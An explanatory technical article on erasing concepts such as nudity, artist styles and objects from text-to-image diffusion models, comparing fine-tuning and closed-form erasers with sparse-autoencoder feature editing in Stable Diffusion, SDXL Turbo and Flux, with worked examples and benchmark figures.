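# Removing concepts from text-to-image diffusion models with sparse autoencoder features

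## Background: image generators, concept erasure and sparse autoencoders

Concept erasure aims to stop an image generator from producing one chosen thing, such as nudity, a living artist's style or a kind of object, without harming its other output. Most erasure methods change the generator's weights. A newer approach leaves the weights unchanged and edits the activations, the vectors passed between layers during generation. It uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small additional network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. Some of these features respond to a single concept, such as an object, a style or nudity. Suppressing such a feature during generation may keep the concept out of the image while preserving the rest.

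### How a latent diffusion model makes an image

Stable Diffusion, the open generator behind much of this work, is a latent diffusion model. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures, then makes new ones by starting from pure noise. Doing this on full-size pixels takes a lot of computation. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) reported that training the strongest pixel-based models took hundreds of GPU days, and they moved the process into a compressed space. An image autoencoder (different from a sparse autoencoder) shrinks each picture to a small grid of vectors, called its latent, and a decoder expands a latent back into a picture.

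The network that removes the noise is the denoiser. In Stable Diffusion it is a U-Net, a network that works on the picture at several resolutions; some newer generators use a transformer. Training takes the latent $z$ of a captioned picture and mixes in Gaussian noise $\epsilon$, with a number called the timestep, $t$, setting how much. The denoiser $\epsilon_\theta$ then has to predict the noise that went in:

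$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) \rVert_2^2\right]$$

Here $z_t$ is the noisy latent and $c$ the encoded caption. Generation runs the other way, from a latent $z_T$ of pure noise down to a clean $z_0$. At each timestep the denoiser estimates the noise and the sampler takes part of it away. Tian, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing*, write out one step for a common sampler, DDPM:

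$$z_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(z_t - \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t)\right) + \sigma_t\,\epsilon$$

The constants $\alpha_t$, $\bar\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ come from a preset schedule, and $\epsilon$ is fresh noise. Generating a picture typically takes about 50 steps. The same denoiser runs at every step, so a change inside it acts on each picture dozens of times.

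The text encoder turns each of the prompt's tokens (words or parts of words) into a vector. Stable Diffusion uses a pretrained encoder named CLIP. *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger successor to Stable Diffusion, also called SDXL, with a second text encoder and a U-Net three times the size.

Text and image meet in the cross-attention layers of the denoiser. For each patch, meaning one spatial position in the activations, such a layer computes a query vector from the image side. For each token it computes a key and a value from the text side:

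$$Q = W_Q\,\varphi(z_t), \quad K = W_K\,c, \quad V = W_V\,c, \qquad \text{output} = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Here $\varphi(z_t)$ is the denoiser's current activations and $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The softmax turns the match between a patch's query and each token's key into weights that add up to one, and the patch receives the weighted average of the tokens' values. A patch where a dog is forming will draw mostly on the value for "dog". The weights for each word therefore form a map over the picture, and *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (2022) shows these maps for "bear" and "bird". Stable Diffusion has cross-attention layers at resolutions of 64, 32, 16 and 8, according to *Attend-and-Excite* (2023). At a resolution of 8, each patch spans an eighth of the picture's width.

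One more ingredient, classifier-free guidance, makes the picture follow the prompt more closely. At each timestep the denoiser runs twice, once with the prompt (the conditional pass) and once without it (the unconditional pass), and the sampler exaggerates the difference by a guidance scale $s > 1$:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t) + s\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t)\big)$$

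Suppose the unconditional pass predicts 0.2 for one entry of the latent and the conditional pass predicts 0.3. At $s = 7.5$, a common setting, the sampler uses $0.2 + 7.5 \times 0.1 = 0.95$. Shifting only the conditional prediction by 0.01 changes this result by 0.075, while shifting both predictions by 0.01 changes it by 0.01. Anyone editing activations therefore has to decide which passes to edit.

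### Why people remove concepts, and how existing erasers work

Stable Diffusion was trained on billions of web images, from which it learned to generate pornography and imitate working artists, some of whom have sued its makers. The first release included a filter for unsafe images, but users could turn it off because the code was public. For version 2.0, the developers retrained the model on filtered data, which took 150,000 GPU-hours according to *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023). On the same test prompts, Gandikota and colleagues still found 417 images with exposed body parts from version 2.0, compared with 796 from version 1.4. They proposed editing the trained model instead.

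That method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), is a fine-tuning eraser: it removes a concept $c$ by further training of the weights. A frozen copy of the original model, $\epsilon_{\theta^*}$, supplies the training target

$$\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, t) - \eta\,\big[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, t)\big]$$

which is the guidance formula with its sign reversed, so that a prompt for "Van Gogh" comes to steer away from Van Gogh, with strength $\eta$. The variant ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers and mostly takes effect when the prompt names the concept; ESD-u trains the other layers and also works when the prompt does not.

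*SalUn* (saliency unlearning; Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) fine-tunes only the half of the model's weights that most strongly affect its loss on pictures of the unwanted concept, as measured by the size of their gradients. Training pulls the prediction for the unwanted prompt towards the prediction for a different prompt, and also uses the ordinary diffusion loss on the remaining data to preserve the model's other outputs.

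Unified Concept Editing (UCE) is a closed-form eraser, meaning that it computes the new weights directly and needs no training. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, replace the key and value matrices of cross-attention with the matrix $W$ that minimises

$$\sum_{c_i \in E} \lVert W c_i - W^{\text{old}} c_i^* \rVert^2 + \sum_{c_j \in P} \lVert W c_j - W^{\text{old}} c_j \rVert^2$$

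where $E$ holds the concepts to erase, $c_i^*$ is a substitute for each (the word "art" for an artist's name, say) and $P$ holds the concepts to preserve. An exact formula gives the minimum, and the edit takes less than a minute.

These methods are old by the field's standards but still serve as baselines. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) runs both ESD-x and UCE. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) uses UCE as a baseline because it applies to any architecture with linear cross-attention projections, and *Empty SPACE* (2026) extends UCE's update to make the edited matrix sparse.

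All of these methods change a very large number of weights, which makes it hard to tell what else the edit has changed. This drawback motivates the work on SAEs.

### Sparse autoencoders

The entries of an activation vector are hard to interpret one at a time, since a single entry may respond in several unrelated contexts. An SAE offers a different description of the same vector. Much of the recipe comes from language models. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, who trained SAEs on GPT-2 small and GPT-4, start from this form:

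$$z = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

The input $x$ has $d$ numbers. The encoder turns it into $n$ activations $z_1, \dots, z_n$, one per feature, with $n$ usually several times $d$ or more; ReLU sets negative values to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the vector. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the decoder direction $f_i$ of feature $i$, so the reconstruction is a weighted sum, $\hat x = b_{\text{pre}} + \sum_i z_i f_i$. (Here $z$ no longer means the compressed picture. Gao and colleagues also call features "latents", which in image generation is another word with a prior owner.)

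The SAE's input $x$ depends on where in the model the SAE is attached. In the denoiser, a block outputs a grid of patches, and each patch gives one input vector at each timestep, so a 16 by 16 grid gives 256 training examples per timestep. In the text encoder, each prompt token gives one input vector.

The basic training loss adds a penalty on the activations to the reconstruction error:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat x \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

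Without the penalty the SAE could use hundreds of features for every vector, and there would be little reason for any one of them to match a concept. But the penalty also shrinks the activations that ought to be large, and $\lambda$ takes tuning. Gao and colleagues therefore prefer the TopK rule, which keeps the $k$ largest activations and sets all others to zero:

$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big)$$

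TopK sparse autoencoders set the number of active features directly and can use reconstruction error alone as the loss. In reported comparisons, they also reconstructed their inputs better than ReLU autoencoders at equal sparsity.

With a fixed $k$, a patch of empty sky gets as many active features as a patch containing a face. *SAeUron* (Cywiński and Deja, 2025) trains SAEs on Stable Diffusion with a variant called BatchTopK, which keeps the $B \times k$ largest activations across a batch of $B$ vectors. With four vectors and $k = 2$, it keeps eight activations, of which one vector may have five and another none. The SAEs used more features for the centre of the picture than for its borders. After training, the limit is again a fixed $k$ per vector.

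Large SAEs also tend to accumulate dead features, which never activate and so contribute nothing. Gao and colleagues counted a feature as dead after 10 million tokens without an activation, and without countermeasures they found up to 90% dead. Two measures brought the share down to 7% in their largest SAE, which had 16 million features. They initialised the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, and they added an auxiliary loss. This second loss takes the part of the input that the SAE failed to reconstruct, $e = x - \hat x$, and builds an estimate $\hat e$ of it from the $k_{\text{aux}}$ dead features with the largest activations before the TopK cut:

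$$L = \lVert x - \hat x \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert e - \hat e \rVert_2^2$$

The dead features now influence the loss, so training can make them useful, though it does not always succeed. On synthetic data, *SynthSAEBench* (2026) still found dead features in BatchTopK SAEs with an average of 15 active features per input, although most of the dead features did fire rarely.

### A toy example

Take an activation vector with three entries, $x = (1.9,\ 3.6,\ 1.5)$, from a patch in a picture of a dog in a brick-mosaic style. Let $b_{\text{pre}}$ be zero, and suppose the encoder activates two features:

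- "dog", with direction $(0.6,\ 0.8,\ 0)$ and activation 3
- "brick", with direction $(0,\ 0.6,\ 0.8)$ and activation 2

The reconstruction is

$$\hat x = 3\,(0.6,\ 0.8,\ 0) + 2\,(0,\ 0.6,\ 0.8) = (1.8,\ 3.6,\ 1.6)$$

and the error is $x - \hat x = (0.1,\ 0,\ -0.1)$. Ablation sets the brick activation to zero, which leaves $(1.8,\ 2.4,\ 0)$. Adding the error back gives $(1.9,\ 2.4,\ -0.1)$, and this vector goes on to the next block. The error term is worth keeping, because otherwise every patch would lose whatever the SAE fails to capture, whether or not the concept is present.

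Ablation does not remove the brick style entirely. The brick and dog directions overlap (their dot product is 0.48), so a later layer that measures the reconstruction along the brick direction still gets 1.44, down from 3.44. This is one reason to go further than ablation. A multiplier of $-1$ turns the brick activation from 2 into $-2$, the reconstruction becomes $(1.8,\ 1.2,\ -1.6)$, and the measurement along the brick direction falls to $-0.56$. This also weakens the dog. The measurement along the dog direction was 3.96 at the start and 3.0 after ablation, and it is now 2.04. Clamping, which fixes an activation at a chosen value whatever the input, involves the same trade-off.

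### How researchers measure removal

An eraser can fail by leaving the concept in place or by damaging the model's ability to generate other things, and a useful test has to catch both. The usual benchmark for styles and objects is *UnlearnCanvas*. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024) collected 20 photographs for each of 20 objects and used a commercial image editor to render each photograph in 60 styles. They evaluated on 50 of the styles and held back the other 10. They also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on these pictures so that it can produce any of the objects in any of the styles, and trained classifiers to recognise the style and the object.

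The UnlearnCanvas styles are deliberately easy to tell apart. A classifier trained on real paintings from WikiArt recognised the style in only 56.7% of the images from a Stable Diffusion 2.0 model fine-tuned on those paintings. The corresponding figure for UnlearnCanvas styles is 98%. The scores are therefore precise, but an app's filters are more clearly defined targets than a real painter's style.

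Three percentages measure the effect of removing a concept. Unlearning accuracy (UA) is the share of images prompted with the removed concept in which the classifier no longer recognises it. In-domain retain accuracy (IRA) is the share of images of other concepts of the same kind that the classifier still recognises, and cross-domain retain accuracy (CRA) is the share for concepts of the other kind. If the removed concept is a style, IRA covers the other styles and CRA covers objects.

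Suppose an eraser removes the Van Gogh style. If the style classifier still labels 6 of 100 images prompted with that style as Van Gogh, unlearning accuracy (UA) is 94%. The tester then makes 20 images in each of the 49 other styles, 980 in all. If the style classifier identifies the right style in 882 of them, in-domain retain accuracy (IRA) is 90%. If the object classifier identifies the right object in 931 of them, cross-domain retain accuracy (CRA) is 95%.

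One weakness of UA is that it counts any unrecognisable picture as a success. When Zhang and colleagues removed objects with ESD, the model often produced shapeless textures that the classifier labelled "Sea" or "Trees". Scores also depend on the settings. The benchmark runs ESD as ESD-x throughout, even for objects, where ESD's inventors consider ESD-u better.

To test whether a model still produces nudity, most researchers use I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts), a set of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce unsafe pictures, although many contain no explicit wording. A detector named NudeNet searches the pictures for exposed body parts, and the score is a count. Counts depend on the set-up, so only figures from the same paper are safe to compare. For unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4, Gandikota and colleagues report 796 images with exposed parts, while Cywiński and Deja report 743 exposed parts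 after discarding detections with a confidence below 0.6. NudeNet also raises false alarms, more for some body parts than for others, and Zhang and colleagues object that I2P has no ground truth for what counts as unsafe.

Two further scores track general quality. Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares a set of generated pictures with a reference set. An image-recognition network turns every picture into a vector, and FID measures how far apart the two clouds of vectors lie, using their means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$:

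$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_g - \mu_r \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\big(\Sigma_g + \Sigma_r - 2(\Sigma_g \Sigma_r)^{1/2}\big)$$

The subscripts stand for generated and reference, and a lower score is better. CLIPScore measures how well a picture fits its prompt. It is the cosine similarity between CLIP's vectors for the picture and the prompt, usually multiplied by 100, and a higher score is better.

Researchers commonly compute FID and CLIPScore on 30,000 captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. On these captions, unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 has an FID of about 14 and a CLIPScore of about 31. When Gandikota and colleagues erased 500 artists at once with UCE, FID rose to 72.4 and CLIPScore fell to 21.1, which indicates a badly damaged model. Small differences mean much less. For example, ESD-u lowered FID from 14.50 to 13.68, and its inventors suggest this is because COCO contains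 no nudity, so the images from a model without nudity resemble it more closely. FID values on UnlearnCanvas range from about 54 to 182 for the nine erasers in the original benchmark and cannot be compared with those from COCO.

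## What sparse features in SDXL Turbo represent

Suppressing a feature can remove a concept only if the feature corresponds to that concept and affects the picture. In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) examined both conditions in SDXL Turbo, a fast version of SDXL, to understand the model and edit its pictures. Deleting objects was one of the harder of the nine kinds of edit they tried.

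### A one-step model and four of its blocks

SDXL Turbo is a distilled model trained to produce pictures like SDXL's in one to four steps instead of dozens. With a single step, the denoiser runs once per picture, so each block produces one activation vector per patch instead of one for every timestep. SDXL Turbo also works without classifier-free guidance by default, so there is no unconditional pass. Surkov and colleagues found the model convenient for these reasons and because its U-Net divides naturally into a few parts.

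Eleven of those parts are transformer blocks with cross-attention, where the prompt enters the denoiser. Each block adds an update to the vectors it receives. For the patch at position $(i, j)$,

$$D^{\text{out}}_{ij} = D^{\text{in}}_{ij} + \Delta D_{ij}, \qquad \Delta D_{ij} = T(D^{\text{in}}, c)_{ij}$$

where $T$ is the function the block computes and $c$ is the encoded prompt. The researchers trained their SAEs on the update $\Delta D$. The block's full output also contains everything that earlier layers added, so a feature found there might have originated anywhere upstream. A feature found in the update is part of what this particular block contributes, and that makes it possible to compare the roles of blocks.

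The researchers chose which blocks to study by skipping each block's update in turn and looking at how the picture changed. They later repeated the test with LPIPS, a distance between two images based on the internal activations of an image-recognition network (zero means no difference). Over 20 prompts, skipping any one of four blocks near the middle of the U-Net changed the picture by an average of 0.345 to 0.521, compared with 0.161 to 0.281 for the other seven cross-attention blocks. Some of the U-Net's convolutional blocks, which do not read the prompt, had larger effects, up to 0.851. The researchers did not train SAEs on those blocks, so their account of the model is incomplete.

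The training data came from 1.5 million captions. At 16 by 16 patches per picture, this gave 384 million vectors of 1,280 entries for each block. Each SAE has 5,120 features and was trained with the TopK rule and the auxiliary loss for dead features. No features ended up dead. The first SAEs allowed 10 active features per patch, and the best ones allowed 160.

With 10 active features, the SAEs accounted for between 59% and 74% of the variance in the updates, depending on the block. That leaves a good deal out. When Surkov and colleagues replaced the update of one block, down.2.1, with its reconstruction, the pictures changed by an LPIPS of 0.258, about half the effect of skipping the block altogether. For their edits they therefore kept the original update and added a multiple of the feature's decoder direction $f$ to it:

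$$\Delta D'_{ij} = \Delta D_{ij} + \beta\, S_{ij}\, f$$

Here $S_{ij}$ is the feature's activation at that patch. Setting $\beta = -1$ ablates the feature, but in the examples where the study describes a feature as turned off, $\beta$ is between $-6$ and $-16$. A $\beta$ of $-6$ multiplies the activation by $-5$ instead of setting it to zero, so ablation would presumably change the images less.

### What the features in each block do

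If a feature is meaningful, the pictures that activate it should have something in common. As a first check, the researchers drew ten pictures at random for each feature from the top 5% of those that activated it, and computed the average CLIP similarity between pairs. For comparison, pictures from unrelated prompts score 0.57 and pictures from the same prompt score 0.89.

| Block | Suggested role | Change when the block is skipped (LPIPS) | Similarity of a feature's top pictures | Same, for single neurons |
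|---|---|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | composition | 0.512 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| mid.0 | abstract semantics | 0.345 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| up.0.0 | local detail | 0.395 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| up.0.1 | colour and texture | 0.521 | 0.73 | 0.66 |

SAE features outperform neurons in every block, though only slightly in mid.0. The evidence for the suggested roles is much stronger for some blocks than for others.

Down.2.1 has the features that are easiest to interpret. For a prompt describing a professor sloth in a tuxedo at a barbecue party, several of the block's nine most active features matched parts of the description. Feature 4539 was active on the sloth, and setting $\beta = -6$ for it removed the sloth's cartoon-like face. The same setting removed the umbrellas and tents when applied to feature 4608, and the people in the background when applied to feature 567. Strengthening these features made the matching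 parts of the image more prominent and sometimes changed them.

The features of this block were also clear enough to label automatically. For each feature, the researchers showed the vision-language model GPT-4o some unrelated pictures, some with rising activation, and the strongest examples with the inactive regions masked. Its labels include "Eyewear: glasses and sunglasses" and "Indoor plants and greenery". The labels fit the top pictures better than random ones, with a CLIP similarity of 0.21 compared with 0.12. Pictures generated directly from the labels scored 0.25.

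In a further test, the researchers used an empty prompt, switched off every feature in the block except one, and compared the resulting picture with that feature's label. The similarity was 0.19, close to the 0.21 for pictures that activate the feature naturally. GPT-4o was not shown these empty-prompt pictures when it labeled the features, so the match is good evidence that the features help to produce what their labels describe. Some of the features are relevant to safety. *Concept Acupuncturist* (Xiahou, Qin and colleagues, 2026) later used SAEs of this kind to build an eraser and found that features related to "naked" were strongly active in down.2.1.

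Up.0.1 affects how things look more than which things appear. For the sloth prompt, its top features concerned shadows, glowing lights and fur texture. Weakening a feature often had the opposite effect to strengthening it. With feature 3936, one produced blue and the other orange. On an empty prompt, single features from this block produce images that look like textures. Their CLIP similarity to the word "texture" is 0.20, slightly above the 0.18 for photographs of real textures. The regions where a feature is active are also more uniform in colour than in the other three blocks. Feature 4977 adds tiger stripes, and when the researchers applied it only to a pirate's face or a cat's body, that area gained tiger fur.

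The features of up.0.0 mostly represent small parts of things, such as the buttons on a suit, collars, an animal's lower jaw or the top of a tent. Six of the nine most active features in the sloth picture had the effects one would expect from the pictures that activate them most. These features seem to need a suitable context, since activating them on an empty prompt produces abstract images with no clear relation to the pictures that normally activate them. Automatic labels were unsatisfactory for this block, as they were for mid.0 and up.0.1.

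The evidence about what mid.0 does is weak. Some of its features are active at particular positions, such as the border of the picture, the lower right of a face or the left edge of the main object. The pictures that activate the features most strongly are consistent enough to name many of them. But changing the features has very little effect, even at $\beta = -16$. Surkov and colleagues treat the block's role as unsettled, and the label "abstract semantics" is a guess based on where the features are active.

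Blocks also differ in how far an edit spreads beyond the feature's active area. The researchers measured how much edits changed pixels inside and outside this area, summing the differences over the three colour channels. At $\beta = -10$, features of up.0.1 changed pixels inside the area by 125 on average and those outside by 27. For down.2.1 the figures were 148 and 116. (The caption for this comparison gives the two columns in the reverse order, but the accompanying text fits only the reading used here.) Suppressing a down.2.1 feature is therefore likely to disturb the rest of the scene, even though it may be the natural choice for removing an object.

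### From one step to many, and to Flux

Most generators take more than one step, so the practical value of these SAEs depends on whether they work outside their training setting. The 2025 version of the study tested this on 100 images from SDXL Turbo with four steps (25,600 patches) and 100 from the original SDXL with 20 steps (102,400 patches). The SAEs were not trained on either setting, but their explained variance stayed high from the first step to the last in both. The set of active features also settled quickly, overlapping heavily from one step to the next for most of the process.

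Edits also carried over to SDXL, but the result depended on how the feature was added to the two passes of classifier-free guidance. Adding the tiger feature to both the conditional and the unconditional pass left no visible tiger texture, even at twice the usual strength. Adding it to the conditional pass alone worked, and also subtracting it from the unconditional pass worked best. This fits the guidance formula, which amplifies a shift in the conditional prediction alone but not one that both passes share. At a guidance scale of 7.5, opposite shifts in the two passes have $2 \times 7.5 - 1 = 14$ times the effect of a shared shift. A concept can be removed the same way, by subtracting its feature from the conditional pass and adding it to the unconditional pass.

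In a multi-step model, edits can also start at different steps. The researchers used 25 steps and applied features either throughout or only from step 5, 10, 15 or 20 onwards. Starting later preserved more of the original picture. Features from up.0.1 took effect later in the process than those from down.2.1, which fits their roles. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports a similar order in a multi-step model, where style can still be edited after the composition is final, but only minor textures can change in the last stages. SDXL Turbo appears to go through much the same sequence within a single step, from one block to the next.

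The block names and roles are specific to the SDXL family, and other models need their own search for useful blocks. Surkov and colleagues searched Flux-schnell, a newer few-step generator whose denoiser is a transformer. They chose layer 18 because its activations were unusually large and edits there had strong effects. Their SAE has 12,288 features, with 20 active per patch, and they trained it on images generated in one step from a million prompts. Its features also worked in four-step generation and in Flux-dev, a related model run with 25 steps.

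A change to layer 18 alone needed a very high strength, up to 50, to show up in the picture. Adding the same direction at every layer from 18 to 56 gave better results at strengths around 1. The researchers guess that the normalisation layers, which rescale activations inside the network, handle many small changes better than one big one.

### The editing benchmark

The study includes a benchmark, RIEBench, because hand-picked examples can make any method look good. It has 20 to 47 examples for each of nine kinds of edit. Each example has two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "a cute little bunny with big eyes" and the same phrase with "pig" in place of "bunny". The model generates both pictures from the same starting noise, and a segmentation model marks the bunny and the pig. The method then moves features from one generation process into the other to make the bunny more pig-like.

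To choose the features, the researchers took each feature's share of the total activation inside the two marked regions and subtracted one from the other:

$$\gamma_\rho = \frac{s_\rho^{\text{pig}}}{\sum_{\rho'} s_{\rho'}^{\text{pig}}} - \frac{s_\rho^{\text{bunny}}}{\sum_{\rho'} s_{\rho'}^{\text{bunny}}}$$

Here $s_\rho$ is the average activation of feature $\rho$ in the region. A feature that accounts for 6% of the activation on the pig and 1% on the bunny scores 0.05. The method adds the features with the highest scores to the bunny's generation and subtracts those with the lowest. It applies the same update to every patch in the region. A good edit raises the image's CLIP similarity to the pig prompt while keeping its LPIPS distance from the original bunny image small.

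One comparison method did the same with neurons, and the other, a form of activation steering, transferred the averaged update of the whole block without splitting it into features. In most categories, the three methods did about equally well for a given amount of change to the picture. SAE features and steering were clearly better than neurons at changing content, colour, material and style. Neurons were best at swapping objects when large changes to the picture were acceptable. No method could change a pose, which is unsurprising because every patch in a region receives the same update.

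The SAE edits used 40 to 640 features, while the neuron edits used 12,800 to 204,800 neurons. The smaller number helps with interpretation, since a person can look through 40 features. It gives less support to the idea that SAEs edit better, because plain steering did as well without an SAE.

The benchmark also tests what each block does. Edits to colour, material, background and style mostly used features from up.0.1, and edits to objects, content and pose mostly used features from up.0.0. Edits rarely used down.2.1, despite its strong effects elsewhere. One possible reason is that the paired images share their noise and most of their prompt, so their compositions are already similar and their composition features hardly differ.

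The method deleted objects poorly. In one of the 43 examples, the original prompt describes a cat wearing headphones on a gray background, and the second prompt leaves out the headphones. The method marks the headphones, subtracts the features that stand out there, and adds the features found in the same place in the picture without headphones. The headphones then appeared somewhere else in the picture, which Surkov and colleagues call a frequent failure. On Flux-schnell, neither SAE features nor steering deleted objects well. The researchers suggest choosing the features better or subtracting them across the whole picture.

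### Why adding a thing is easier than removing it

The headphones edit covered only the patches where headphones had been, and the prompt still included the word. Cross-attention kept supplying it to every other patch, so the model could draw headphones somewhere else. Subtracting the feature everywhere leaves no patch unedited, but the prompt can still affect the image through other blocks. All 11 cross-attention blocks receive the prompt, and the SAEs cover only four of them. The study notes that its method may also miss features that depend on several blocks together.

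A concept can also be spread over several features within one block, which is called feature splitting. In the sloth picture, suppressing any of three features in down.2.1 (1674, 3119 and 2345) removed at least some of the chains of lights in the background. Splitting makes removal harder. Suppose that later layers draw lights wherever some quantity exceeds 1, and that each of three features adds 2 to it. Switching on any one of them is enough to add lights to a picture that has none. In a picture where all three are active, the total is 6, and ablating one still leaves 4. Multiplying that feature by $-1$ instead brings the total down to 2, which is still above the threshold. A multiplier of $-5$ gives $-10 + 4 = -6$ and removes the lights, but such a large change may well damage other parts of the picture.

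Features can also stay inactive when their concept is present. To test this in down.2.1, the researchers generated pictures from the 100 captions closest to each feature's label. On average, the feature was active somewhere in 60% of these pictures and covered more than a tenth of the area in 40%. For unrelated captions, the figures were 6% and 0.3%. The features are therefore selective, but on average a feature was absent from four in ten pictures where one might expect it. Some of these gaps may come from inaccurate labels, or from SDXL Turbo ignoring part of a caption. Where the concept appeared without its feature, neither ablation nor a negative multiplier would change anything, because the activation is already zero. By contrast, the tiger feature can be added to a pirate's face at any strength, even if it was inactive there.

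## Training an autoencoder for concept removal

Whether an SAE has features for a particular concept depends on which block it is trained on, which images it learns from, how many features it has, and how training handles the timesteps. Cywiński and Deja describe these choices in detail for SAeUron, their concept removal method for Stable Diffusion, and several later methods build on their approach.

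### Choosing the block

Cywiński and Deja replaced each cross-attention block in turn with the identity function, which passes its input on unchanged, to see how the images changed. Styles were most affected by replacing up.1.2, which removed them almost completely. (The labels give the half of the U-Net, the stage and the block within the stage, counting from zero.) Replacing up.1.1 did the most damage to objects, but they were still visible, though badly degraded, so other parts of the denoiser must help to draw them. Erasing objects by changing only up.1.1 may therefore be harder than erasing styles by changing only up.1.2.

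For SDXL Turbo, researchers skipped blocks to see how much the picture changed in any respect. For concept removal, a better guide is whether skipping a block damages the attribute to be removed. Still, the published evidence for these two blocks is example pictures without scores, and Cywiński and Deja used up.1.1 again for nudity.

The best block may also depend on the concept. In *Revelio*, Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram (2024) trained SAEs on several layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and checked whether the ten photographs that most activated a feature belonged to the same class. They measured this by the standard deviation of the class numbers, so lower is better. On Caltech-101, which includes objects as different as ships and elephants, the middle layer of the U-Net scored 9.35 and a later layer 21.33. On photographs of cat and dog breeds, the later layer did better, with 8.59 against 9.48.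 The breed result is weak, because randomly chosen photographs from the 37 breeds would score about 10.

In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) found less specialisation, as they could predict a picture's layout from any of the three blocks they studied in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Because the evidence is mixed, it makes sense to repeat the search for each model and each kind of concept.

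### Collecting the training data

For the UnlearnCanvas benchmark, Cywiński and Deja used 80 one-sentence prompts for each of the 20 objects. They added endings such as "in Cartoon style" to cover the styles. The benchmark's evaluation uses the same objects and styles but none of these prompts.

Cywiński and Deja generated each picture in 50 timesteps and saved the block's output at every step. The output has 16 by 16 patches, each a vector of 1,280 numbers, so one picture gives $50 \times 256 = 12{,}800$ training vectors. At two bytes per number, the vectors take up about 33 megabytes per picture, or 33 gigabytes for a thousand pictures, and the paper lists this storage among the method's drawbacks. During training, the SAE receives the vectors without their position or timestep.

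The SAE sits between the chosen block and the next one and takes the block's full output as input, whereas the SDXL Turbo SAEs take only the update the block adds to its input. The full output should work better for removal because it also contains what earlier layers contributed to the concept.

The training vectors all came from the conditional pass, but during generation SAeUron applies the SAE to both the conditional and unconditional passes. The SAEs also worked when Cywiński and Deja generated images in 100 timesteps, twice the number used in training.

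To remove nudity, they trained another SAE on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 30,000 captions from COCO. They added the prompts "naked man" and "naked woman" so that the SAE could learn features for nudity. In both experiments, they knew what they wanted to remove and included it in the training data.

### Size, sparsity and cost

Each SAE has 20,480 features, 16 times the length of the input vector. The BatchTopK rule allows an average of 32 active features per patch, or 8,192 per picture. The actual number per picture ranged from 5,103 to 11,276.

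The SAE for objects left 18.1% of the variance in the activations unexplained, and the SAE for styles left 19.8%. These figures are lower than those for the first SDXL Turbo SAEs, which used fewer active features, though the models and blocks also differ. SAeUron adds the unexplained part back before passing the vector to the next block, so any trace of the concept in that part remains, however well the features are chosen.

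Training took 27 hours and 40 minutes for objects and 59 hours for styles, on a single NVIDIA RTX A5000 graphics card. The style SAE took longer because it went through its data ten times instead of five. Cywiński and Deja compare the requirements with those of other erasers:

| Method | Memory (GB) | Storage (GB) |
|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| UCE | 5.1 | 1.7 |
| ESD | 17.8 | 4.3 |
| SalUn | 30.8 | 4.0 |

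The 0.2 gigabytes match the size of one trained SAE, which has about 52 million weights at four bytes each. They do not include the saved activations, which take up far more space during training. SAeUron also slows generation by 1.92% because the SAE runs at every timestep, while erasers that only change existing weights add no such delay.

Whether training an SAE is worthwhile depends mainly on how many concepts one wants to remove. A fine-tuning eraser needs a new round of training for each concept, while one SAE can be used to remove many. Cywiński and Deja got good style removal with SAEs trained on only 100 to 1,000 pictures, in less total time than the fine-tuning erasers in their comparison. They concede that their method may be inefficient for removing a single concept.

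### One SAE for all timesteps, or several

SAeUron trains one SAE per block on activations from all timesteps, even though the denoiser's activations change as the image forms. Kim et al. and Tinaz et al. instead trained a separate SAE for each timestep to study how images form.

Training separate SAEs for different timesteps shows when a concept becomes distinct. On Caltech-101, Kim and colleagues' score (lower is better) improved from 9.35 at timestep 25 to 8.17 at timestep 200, then worsened to 16.65 at timestep 500, where the picture is much noisier. Each SAE had 81,920 features and took only about an hour to train, because they averaged all patches of a picture into one vector. However, an SAE trained this way does not show which patches contain the concept.

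Tinaz and colleagues trained 18 separate SAEs on pictures from 200,000 prompts, one for each combination of three blocks, three timesteps and two guidance passes. A feature in one of these SAEs has no fixed counterpart in the others, so to follow a "cartoon" feature from the middle of generation to the beginning and end, they had to look for features whose labels had similar meanings. An eraser built this way for 50 timesteps would need 50 SAEs per block, with features chosen separately in each.

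In the same experiment, adding the cartoon feature early changed the composition without making the picture look like a cartoon. Suppressing a style feature from the first step may therefore disturb the layout for little benefit.

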